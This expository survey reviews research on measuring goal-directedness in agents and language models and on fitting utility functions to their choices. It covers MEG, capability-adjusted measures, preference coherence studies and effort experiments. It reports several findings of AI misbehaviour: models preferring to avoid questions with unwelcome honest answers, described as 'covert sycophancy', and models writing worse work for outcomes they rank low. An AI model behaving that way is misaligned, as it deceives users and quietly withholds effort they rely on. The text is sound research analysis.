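They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and the contents of the square ahead. This gives 24 possible contexts, and $M_d$ averages over all the ways of assigning probabilities to moves in each context. The agent hypothesis assigns the triangle one of the four balloons as a goal and assumes that it takes a best step towards that balloon except for a fraction ε of the time. $M_g$ averages over the balloons and over ε. Under this model, unlike under a soft-optimal policy, a disastrous mistake is no less likely than a trivial one.

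The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number marks the better explanation.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
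| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as for the magenta balloon, means odds of nearly a thousand to one in favour of an agent. Taking the long way round to the blue balloon still counts as agency, because a simple rule would have had trouble getting there at all. For the triangle whose apparent goal changes, Orseau and his co-authors used a version of the agent hypothesis that allows occasional switches of goal. With a fixed goal, the figure would have been 92.1 and the comparison would have favoured a device.

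Comparing only two hypotheses can favour one that predicts worse than chance. For the randomly moving triangle, the test gives a 92% probability that it is a device, but guessing each move at random would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation. MEG's comparison with chance would reveal this. The result for the wall-following triangle also depends on the list of goals, which includes the four balloons but not "keep away from walls".

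*Agents and Devices* proposes a general version of the test that weights every possible rule and every possible goal by simplicity. Under this version, even a purely reactive system can count as an agent. For example, the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo can play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's numbers.

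As with the chess program, though, a short description of the moves can itself contain a planner and a goal, so the agent hypothesis never gains more than the length of the planner. Orseau and his co-authors suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, so that a device is penalised for the time it spends planning. The agent hypothesis has no such penalty, so almost anything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate. Each correction is reasonable, but whether a borderline system counts as an agent then depends on how large the modeller makes the penalties.

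### Allowing for what the system is able to do

A poor score can mean that a system isn't pursuing the objective, or that it is pursuing it badly. MEG doesn't separate these, since for a given utility function it looks only at how well the system does. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has. Their measure is

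$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here $R_\pi$ is the model's actual result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random choice, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the result that a system with the same abilities would get by making full use of them. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, though the result may still be poor.

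In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10% each time. If there are four blocks to choose from, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16.2 cm. If it measures perfectly when measuring is its only task, it could have averaged 17 cm, so it scores (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6. If its measurements are poor enough that it could have averaged only 16.6 cm, it scores 0.75 for the same towers.

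Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by giving it each part of the task separately, recording its errors, and simulating a system that made errors of the same size but always acted on its best estimate. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and to build the towers while the environment sometimes replaced its action with a random one or interrupted it with a passage from Wikipedia. A final task combined these tasks.

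Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were tested in March and April 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. None was fully goal-directed on the task of measuring blocks or on the combined task of measuring them and building two towers, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models usually fell short by taking too few measurements. Every model measured the blocks less often when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

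Scores on the measure differed from task performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at following a given building plan, yet did no better than the others when they also had to devise the plan, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

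The length of the conversation wasn't the main reason the Gemini models did worse when they had to manage the whole task themselves. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the models through the parts one at a time in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better that way.

It is harder to rule out that the models were serving another objective. Developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be optimising a mixture of accuracy and brevity rather well. Everitt and colleagues say they measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. Their scores therefore show how well "it is trying to build the tallest tower" fits the behaviour, but not whether some other objective would fit better. The method also needs tasks that divide neatly into parts, and it assumes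 that a model makes closer to full use of its abilities on a small task than on a large one. Otherwise, the small tasks would underestimate the model's abilities.

### Objections from missing cheese, stones and black holes

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score objectively measures a system. Several of their examples alter the story of the mouse. They also looked for goals in the weights of small neural networks, rather than in behaviour, and found none.

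If the grid contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random is following an optimal policy, and a careless definition would count it as pursuing cheese. MEG gives the mouse a score of zero because nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true, and harmless if the score measures evidence, since a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether the mouse is pursuing cheese. But a hungry mouse that searches every corner also scores zero. Finding out what it is after would require putting cheese in the grid or measuring something the search does affect, such as how many squares the mouse visits.

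Rajcic and Søgaard next replace the mouse with a stone. The stone cannot move, so its behaviour is both random and optimal. MEG is again zero, because a system with only one option can score at most $\log 1 = 0$. They accept that MEG may already deal with this case.

Rajcic and Søgaard think a black hole is a harder case. If one replaces the cheese, the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. Its move is now part of what makes it fall in, so the theorem about utilities that a system cannot affect doesn't apply as worded. The definition still gives the right score, which is zero, because every policy leads to the same utility and the only candidate is random choice. If the modeller thinks the mouse might care how soon it falls in, the time of arrival becomes the target and the score can be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how one sets up the problem, but here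 the answers differ because they answer different questions.

They suggest that the measure of Everitt and colleagues could handle such cases because it accounts for what the system can do. As it stands, the measure is undefined for the stone and for the mouse near the black hole, because the actual, random and best possible results are all the same and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

### Which cheese, and which mouse?

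Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want it now or later, or may just want to stop being hungry. If the mouse only finds one kind of cheese, these hypotheses all make the same predictions and get the same score.

We cannot choose between targets by picking the one with the higher MEG score, because making a target more detailed never lowers its score. If we know whether the mouse got cheddar, brie or nothing, we know whether it got cheese. Any utility function for cheese is therefore also a utility function for kinds of cheese, and the highest score over this larger class must be at least as high. Anyone who keeps looking for a higher score will move towards more detailed goals and end up with the system's own actions. This began to happen in CliffWorld, where a utility function for the nearest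 goal squares scored higher than the actual reward. MacDermott and colleagues note that a penalty on complicated utility functions would help, but somebody has to choose the penalty.

Such hypotheses can be separated by situations in which they predict different behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that had to find its way to a goal square in a grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the route and the model needed a key. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time, which fits the hypothesis that it optimised for reaching the goal, but also the hypothesis that it optimised for both reaching the goal and getting the key.

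The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key, compared with about half of random moves in an open grid. When two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Modelling the system as if it optimised for reaching the goal predicts most of this behaviour, and a utility function that also gave keys a small value would predict it better. That extra term may reflect only a habit of associating keys with progress.

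Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this, given how they describe their own measure. But the choice of framework doesn't make the result arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the environment, the decisions and the utility function will both get a score of 0.19 for the mouse.

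In the last example, two mice move at the same time, and each can smell the cheese and see what the other does. Each mouse's move affects the other's, so the arrows in the diagram form a loop, which a causal Bayesian network cannot contain. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that these methods need exponentially more computation as the number of possible decisions grows, and that they require assumptions about what each player knows and whether the players cooperate.

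The modeller can avoid the loop by dividing time finely enough that each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment earlier, so the arrows only point forwards in time. The modeller can also treat the second mouse as part of the environment, with a fixed rule for responding to what it sees, and compute MEG for the first.

A remaining difficulty is that agents may adapt to each other's behaviour. Suppose the second mouse sees the first one walk away from the cheese. Whether it should follow depends on whether the first mouse is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which it can judge only from how the first mouse generally behaves. But MEG compares the first mouse with imaginary mice that follow other policies, and the second mouse might have learned to respond differently to those. If the second mouse's decision rule is held fixed, the score measures how goal-directed the first mouse looks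 against this particular opponent. The quantal response equilibrium would let every player's behaviour adjust to everyone else's, but MacDermott and colleagues define MEG only for a single decision-maker.

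## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Researchers can collect a system's choices and look for the utility function that fits them best, rather than proposing an objective first, as they must when measuring goal-directedness. This is easy with a language model, which can answer the same question thousands of times, in any wording, with no memory of its earlier answers. Several groups have tried it since 2025, and they disagree about how robust the fitted functions are and whether a good fit shows that a model has preferences.

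### From choices to numbers

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the utility of an option varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. On each occasion the chooser takes whichever option is ahead. If the utilities of $x$ and $y$ vary independently, the probability of choosing $x$ is

$$\Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

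where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. The Bradley–Terry model uses Gumbel noise instead, which leads to the exponential rule. For two options the rule is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - u(y))}}$$

Suppose a language model chooses a kayak over a horse 75% of the time, and a horse over $10 80% of the time. These are odds of 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry utility gaps are $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. Setting the utility of $10 at 0 puts the horse at 1.39 and the kayak at 2.48. The researcher can then predict, before testing it, that the model will choose the kayak over $10 with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time. Thurstone's model, with a variance of ½ for every option, predicts 94%.

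If the model takes the kayak over the $10 only 60% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry utilities can reproduce all three figures. With equal numbers of trials, the best fit puts the kayak at 1.07, the horse at 0.64 and the $10 at 0. It predicts that the model will choose the kayak over the horse 61% of the time instead of 75%, the horse over the $10 66% instead of 80%, and the kayak over the $10 74% instead of 60%. Every prediction is about 14 points out, but the fitted utilities are still higher for the more popular option in all three pairs, so a researcher who checks only which option wins will report a perfect fit.

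### Coherence that rises with scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or a group of AIs gaining citizenship in Japan. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer. For most experiments they asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They fitted utilities to the choices on some pairs and tested them on others.

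Larger and more capable models chose more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices on the test pairs more accurately. Their choices also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. Fitted utilities have remained accurate for newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven of them and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

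Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the utilities met the requirements of decision theory. In larger models, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by particular candidates. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

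Mazeika and colleagues inferred "the emergence of genuine internal utilities" from these results and from finding that they could estimate the utilities from the models' internal states. They argued that developers should examine and reshape these utilities directly. Part of their concern was the content of the utilities. They fitted a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios are sensitive to small differences in utility because the curve is logarithmic. If $a$ is 1 for both countries, a gap of 0.7 in $b$ gives an exchange rate of 2, and a gap of 2.3 gives a rate of 10.

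The fall in circular preferences is weaker evidence of growing coherence than it looks, because greater decisiveness alone can produce it. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three options will form a circle 25% of the time. Someone with a fixed ranking will form one 9% of the time if they follow it in 90% of choices, and about 1% of the time if they follow it in 99%. The ranking is equally coherent in the last two cases. A small model might have much the same ranking as a large one but follow it less reliably.

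Some models also keep answering "A", or keep answering "B", even when the options are swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow "neither". Their evidence is that averaging over the two orders, which turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 choice, makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a real preference between the options and a separate bias towards the letter A, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right.

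### What fits by construction and what doesn't

In the random utility model that Buchanan and Foster identified, the utilities are the language model's scores for word fragments. The probability of sampling a fragment with score $u_i$ is proportional to $e^{u_i/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$, which the user can change, corresponds to $1/\beta$.

Within a single prompt, then, the as-if model cannot fail. A network with random weights would satisfy it perfectly, and its utilities could never form a circle, because they are just numbers. But they are utilities of the letters "A" and "B" in that particular prompt. To get from there to a preference between investments, Buchanan and Foster suppose that

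$$u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$$

where $V_i$ is the utility of the investment that letter $i$ stands for, $\zeta$ is a constant shared by everything in the prompt, and $\kappa$ is the same for all prompts. Whether any such $V$ stays put when the prompt changes is a question that only experiments can answer.

They put it to twelve models in June 2026, offering portfolios with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The model had to answer with one letter, without reasoning first. For open models they read the scores directly. For most of the proprietary ones they estimated the probabilities by asking repeatedly. There were six tests:

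- **Completeness:** the model puts all its probability on the letters on offer.
- **Reflexivity:** when A and B are the same portfolio, each gets half the probability.
- **Monotonicity:** a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk gets the higher probability.
- **Transitivity:** if the model favours X over Y and Y over Z in separate prompts, it favours X over Z.
- **Continuity:** as a portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better, the preference switches somewhere along the way.
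- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** adding a third portfolio that is worse than both of the others leaves the odds between those two unchanged.

All twelve models scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity. The table gives the averages for the other four tests.

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
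| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
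| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

On reflexivity, Llama 3.1 (8B) scored highest, at 0.836, which corresponds to a split of about 58 to 42 between two identical portfolios. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means it gave more than 99% of the probability to one portfolio's letter. On independence, a score of 0.5 means that adding an option nobody should want multiplied or divided the odds between the other two by three. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a factor of about 15.

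The order of the options would have distorted the other tests too, so Buchanan and Foster presented each choice in both orders and took half the difference between the two score gaps. This cancels any fixed bonus for the first position and leaves the part that depends on the portfolios. The high transitivity scores therefore apply to the corrected preferences.

The continuity test was also easy to pass, because it requires only that the preference cross from one side to the other. A preference that rose, dipped and rose again on the way would still score 1.

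A model that chose by tossing a coin would do well on reflexivity and independence, scoring 1 on both, because its odds would always be even. Raising an investment's utility by one unit, equal to one percentage point of return, moves Llama 3.1 (8B)'s score by only 0.04, compared with 1.48 for Gemma 4. Some of Llama's apparent consistency may therefore come from its choices depending less on the difference between portfolios.

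Researchers who need to know how strong a preference is, and not just its direction, should therefore be wary. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of asking a language model for numerical judgements of what a person wants, such as how much they would pay for something. When asked about flights, flats and hotels, six models gave answers that no single utility function could reproduce. These were judgements about another person's preferences, but a program that chooses on a person's behalf relies on such numbers.

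Having run the tests, Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

$$V = \text{return} - r\,(\text{return}^2 + \text{standard deviation}^2)$$

where a larger $r$ means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk-averse, but $r$ ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Take a choice between an expected return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and a return of 4% with a standard deviation of 10%. The fitted utilities are 6.9 and 3.6 for Qwen, which should take the risk, and −1.4 and 2.7 for Ministral, which should not. People who hand an investment decision to a language model without saying how much risk they will accept may get a different portfolio depending on which company's model they use.

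In a final experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to match the choice odds of two utility functions chosen in advance, with $r$ at 0.0001 and 0.0045. On new menus, their method recovered values of 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both trained versions scored above 0.98 on reflexivity, so the bias towards one position is not permanent in such models. The experiment confirms that the method can find a utility function that a model has been trained to match, but it cannot confirm that models without this training contain one, since the formula would fit any system whose choices had the right odds.

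### Choices that a model has to carry out

A model asked which of two states of the world it would prefer does not have to act on its answer. People often say they would choose one thing and then choose another, and economists usually trust the actual choice more. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had models perform the tasks they picked. The model wrote its choice on the first line of its reply and then did the task.

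The researchers tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. In another, it chose which of two questions to answer, most of them real questions from Quora. In the third, it chose between two professional assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off replies in the third experiment after 300 tokens, without telling the model beforehand.

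They fitted a Bradley–Terry model and reported the utilities on the Elo scale that chess players use, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The main preferences were these:

- **Less tedium.** When the task was sorting words or converting temperatures or numerals, models were more likely to take the shorter version than when it was writing metaphors, crossword clues or joke acronyms of similar length. The difference grew with capability, most clearly among models that always reason before answering.
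- **"Leisure" questions.** The researchers let models write about whatever they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these to every type of question from real people, often by hundreds of points.
- **Welcome answers.** A question whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear lost 310 points, enough to reduce an even choice to 14%. Obscene questions lost 463.
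- **Technical work.** Professional, scientific and technical assignments came top, and real estate came bottom.

The models agreed considerably with one another. The median rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for industries.

Wang and colleagues call the third finding covert sycophancy because they interpret dodging an unwelcome question as sparing the user's feelings. They may be right, but the model always had to answer one of the two questions, so the experiment does not show that it would leave a user without an answer. The leisure finding may partly reflect how the questions were written, since a language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote nearly all the questions they were compared with. The researchers tried to prevent this by imitating the casual style of real users.

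Like Buchanan and Foster, they dealt explicitly with position, by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model for the advantage of coming first. For Llama 3.3 70B on the professional assignments, this advantage was 964 points, or odds of 257 to 1. If Llama also preferred one assignment to another by 100 points, it would choose the preferred assignment 64% of the time without the position effect. With the effect, it would choose that assignment 99.8% of the time when it came first and 0.7% of the time when it came second. A researcher who only averaged over the two orders would get 50.2% and conclude that Llama was indifferent.

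More capable models again looked more coherent. On the Quora questions, the probability of a circle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, and preferences grew stronger, with a correlation of 0.51. But Wang and colleagues counted circles in the raw choices, which position still affects. When they left out the models with the largest position biases, the first correlation weakened to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation, −0.43, was no longer statistically significant. For the professional assignments, the correlation was only −0.25 and could easily have been chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a circle is incoherent whatever causes it. This is right if the concern is that somebody could exploit the model, but it leaves open whether capable models have better-ordered preferences or are just less affected by position.

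### Preferences under small changes

If a model prefers a decent generator to a bicycle, it should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder in which a single property, such as the generator's quality, improved with each step. They kept the 100 ladders whose order another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably recover.

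They then compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the options in each order half the time. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, $p_1$ to $p_7$. If the model's choices reflect a single utility for each outcome, the rates should never fall:

$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \cdots \le p_7$$

When Ajayi and colleagues had models choose between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the seven-step curves rose or stayed level at every step. The table gives the percentage for each model.

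| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | – |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8 |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2 | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1 | – |

More capable models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4 Mini, with and without reasoning, and even with reasoning it did no better than Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. Within the GPT-5.4 family, letting the model reason first made a bigger difference than capability did, although it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Ajayi and colleagues caution that a few models dominate the comparison, since the GPT-5.4 family accounts for six of the configurations.

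They also found that curves about life and species were much more orderly than those about religion or personal freedom, and they suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts. There is very little evidence for this, because only one of the 100 ladders was about religion, three were about personal freedom and four were about life and species.

### Why the results differ

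Ajayi and colleagues took their outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, so the subject matter can't explain the disagreement. Much of it comes from how each group defines success. Mazeika and colleagues score one comparison at a time, whereas Ajayi and colleagues fail a curve if the win rate falls at any of the ladder's six steps. If the steps were independent and each had an 8% chance of a fall, about 60% of curves would pass ($0.92^6 \approx 0.61$). A pass rate of 59.5% is therefore compatible with utilities that predict more than nine choices in ten.

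Most pairs from the original 500 outcomes are easy to rank because the options are far apart, as with an asteroid strike and a gift of $10. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are close together by design, so a small shift in a model's preferences can reverse their order. Mazeika and colleagues sought out close pairs when fitting their utilities, but they looked for preference cycles among randomly chosen triples.

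The ladders may still reveal more than noise. GPT-5.4 without reasoning made mistakes in 1% of direct comparisons between steps. Even if all of these fell on neighbouring steps, it would have ranked neighbours wrongly only 3.5% of the time. But by the same rough calculation, a pass rate of 41.3% implies a fall at about 14% of steps. The model usually chooses the better of two generators when comparing them directly, but its choices often don't reflect that ranking when it compares each generator with a bicycle.

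Thurstone's model, unlike Bradley–Terry, allows a curve to fall, because an outcome with a higher average utility but a much larger variance can lose to the bicycle more often than one with a lower average and a smaller variance. This is only a limited defence of the fitted utilities. If a language model almost always picks the higher step in a direct comparison, unequal variances can produce a fall only where the win rate is already close to 0 or 100%.

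The strict test also has a weakness, because a flat curve passes it. If a model prefers the bicycle to every generator, all seven win rates are 0 and the curve counts as coherent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the table, but its average curve was notably flat, and with reasoning only 58% of its curves showed a statistically clear rise. The figure was 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning, which had the lowest score of any model except the base model. Some of Opus's success may come from preferences about the subject that hardly changed with the quality of the generator.

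The studies that found a trend with capability included many weak models, which are often the most swayed by position. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, averaging the two orders makes such a model's choices close to coin tosses, which form circles a quarter of the time. In Wang and colleagues' study, position directly affects the count of circles. Ajayi and colleagues tested fewer weak models and averaged over position. A model that always answers "A" then has a win rate of 50% at every step, and the resulting flat curve passes the test. Sensitivity to position, which lowers small models' coherence in the other two studies, can therefore raise it in this one.

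All three groups may therefore be right about what they measured. As language models improve, their choices depend less on the order of the options and they rank very different outcomes more decisively, but their rankings of similar outcomes remain unreliable. None of the studies includes the strongest current models, so it is unknown whether this still holds. Mazeika and colleagues' best models were GPT-4o and its contemporaries, Buchanan and Foster left out reasoning models, and the third study tested GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, but developers have since released stronger models.

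### A preference or a summary

Mazeika and colleagues make the boldest claim, that the utilities are internal to the models and guide their behaviour. Ajayi and colleagues reject this claim. Citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, they note that one can always fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and they ask for one that also predicts choices about altered options. The models partly meet this standard, since a step's position on its ladder helped predict held-out choices. Ajayi and colleagues think "inherited distributional regularity" describes this better than coherent values do.

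Buchanan and Foster take a middle position. They treat the models as having measurable preferences, and describe these as a model's defaults before it reasons about a choice. They limit the claim to single-letter answers about portfolios, and leave open whether the defaults persist after longer deliberation or extend to other economic decisions.

Wang and colleagues define a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences. By that definition, a good fit is enough for a preference, and even a thermostat might have one. But they also say that models seem to have private preferences in roughly the way individual people do, and that many of these are emergent, in that the training objectives do not readily explain them. That goes further than their experiments can support, because they had no access to the models as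 they were before developers trained them to be assistants. An aversion to real estate could come from the original training text, the later training, or an unlabelled feature of those particular assignments.

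## Whether a fitted objective carries over to new situations and appears inside the system

A utility function that researchers fit to a language model's choices may only summarise those choices. It would be more than a summary if it also predicted how the model behaves in quite different situations, or if something inside the model represented the same objective and affected what the model did. So far, fitted utilities have predicted the advice a model gives well but how hard it works hardly at all, and researchers have found little evidence inside models.

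### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they choose over others, as a person who would rather save 60 pandas than one jellyfish presumably would. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies and various numbers of lives saved, either of animals or of people of various religions and nationalities. The utilities predicted held-out choices accurately and almost always rose with the number of lives saved.

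Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. For example, a model might have to argue for replacing street parking with bike lanes, with the lives of 60 giant pandas depending on the result. Three other language models then compared the two entries without knowing what had been at stake, and decided the winner by majority vote.

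The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear advantage. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that differences in quality would show up with these tasks and judges.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | Combinations with a clear effect |
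|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Exhortation to make the greatest effort | No exhortation | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | – |

Exhortation changed countable features of the texts. For instance, reports on technical failures became 66 words longer on average, and essays used more rare words. The preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on any such feature. The harmful outcomes included research into weapons that would target particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for the harmful outcomes, and those that agreed wrote worse entries than when nothing was at stake.

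### What the null result leaves open

The figure of 0 out of 28 is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges reached no verdict on more than half of the 8,400 pairs, which left about 138 decided comparisons for each combination. Because Zhou and Ackerman corrected for testing 28 combinations at once, the preferred side would have had to win about 64% of those comparisons, by a rough calculation, to count as a clear effect. The overall average is more informative, because it is consistent with a small benefit but not with one close to the effect of exhortation.

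Zhou and Ackerman also chose these four writing tasks because urging the models to try harder improved performance on them. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, a similar prompt had made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. The improvement therefore shows that performance on the writing tasks can reflect extra effort, but not how often such urging works in general.

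Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake, and exhortation improved entries that were already supposed to benefit a children's hospital. These results contradict the explanation that the model cared about both the pandas and the jellyfish and did its best for each because effort had no downside. Such a model would write equally good entries for the two animals, but it would also write better for the pandas than for no outcome at all, and exhortation would not improve its work.

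It is harder to rule out that the models disbelieved the scenario. An intentional maximiser acts on its expectations as well as its objective, so a model that wanted to save pandas would have no reason to write better if it thought the sponsor was imaginary. A reader of the forum post raised this objection. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the models' work, although the prompt presented them in the same way as beneficial ones, and that when the models reasoned in writing, they seemed to believe the scenario much more often than they doubted it.

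The first part of this reply shows that the models responded to the promised outcome, but not that they believed in it. Developers train models to avoid helping with weapons, and a model could have learned to write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, even in a story. The written reasoning is better evidence of belief, but it comes from a separate run of the essay task, because the models did not reason before writing in the main experiment. Preferred outcomes made no difference in the separate run either.

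The only hint of an effect came from the tenth of comparisons with the widest gap in utility, where the preferred side won 57.3%. The forum post traces this to policies, and suggests that models wrote worse for the policies they ranked lowest, which included a national ban on abortion. They did not write better for their favourite policies than for an unspecified outcome. A fitted utility might therefore predict some reluctance at the bottom of the ranking but no extra effort at the top. However, this is one group out of ten, and across the whole range a wider gap did not reliably bring more wins.

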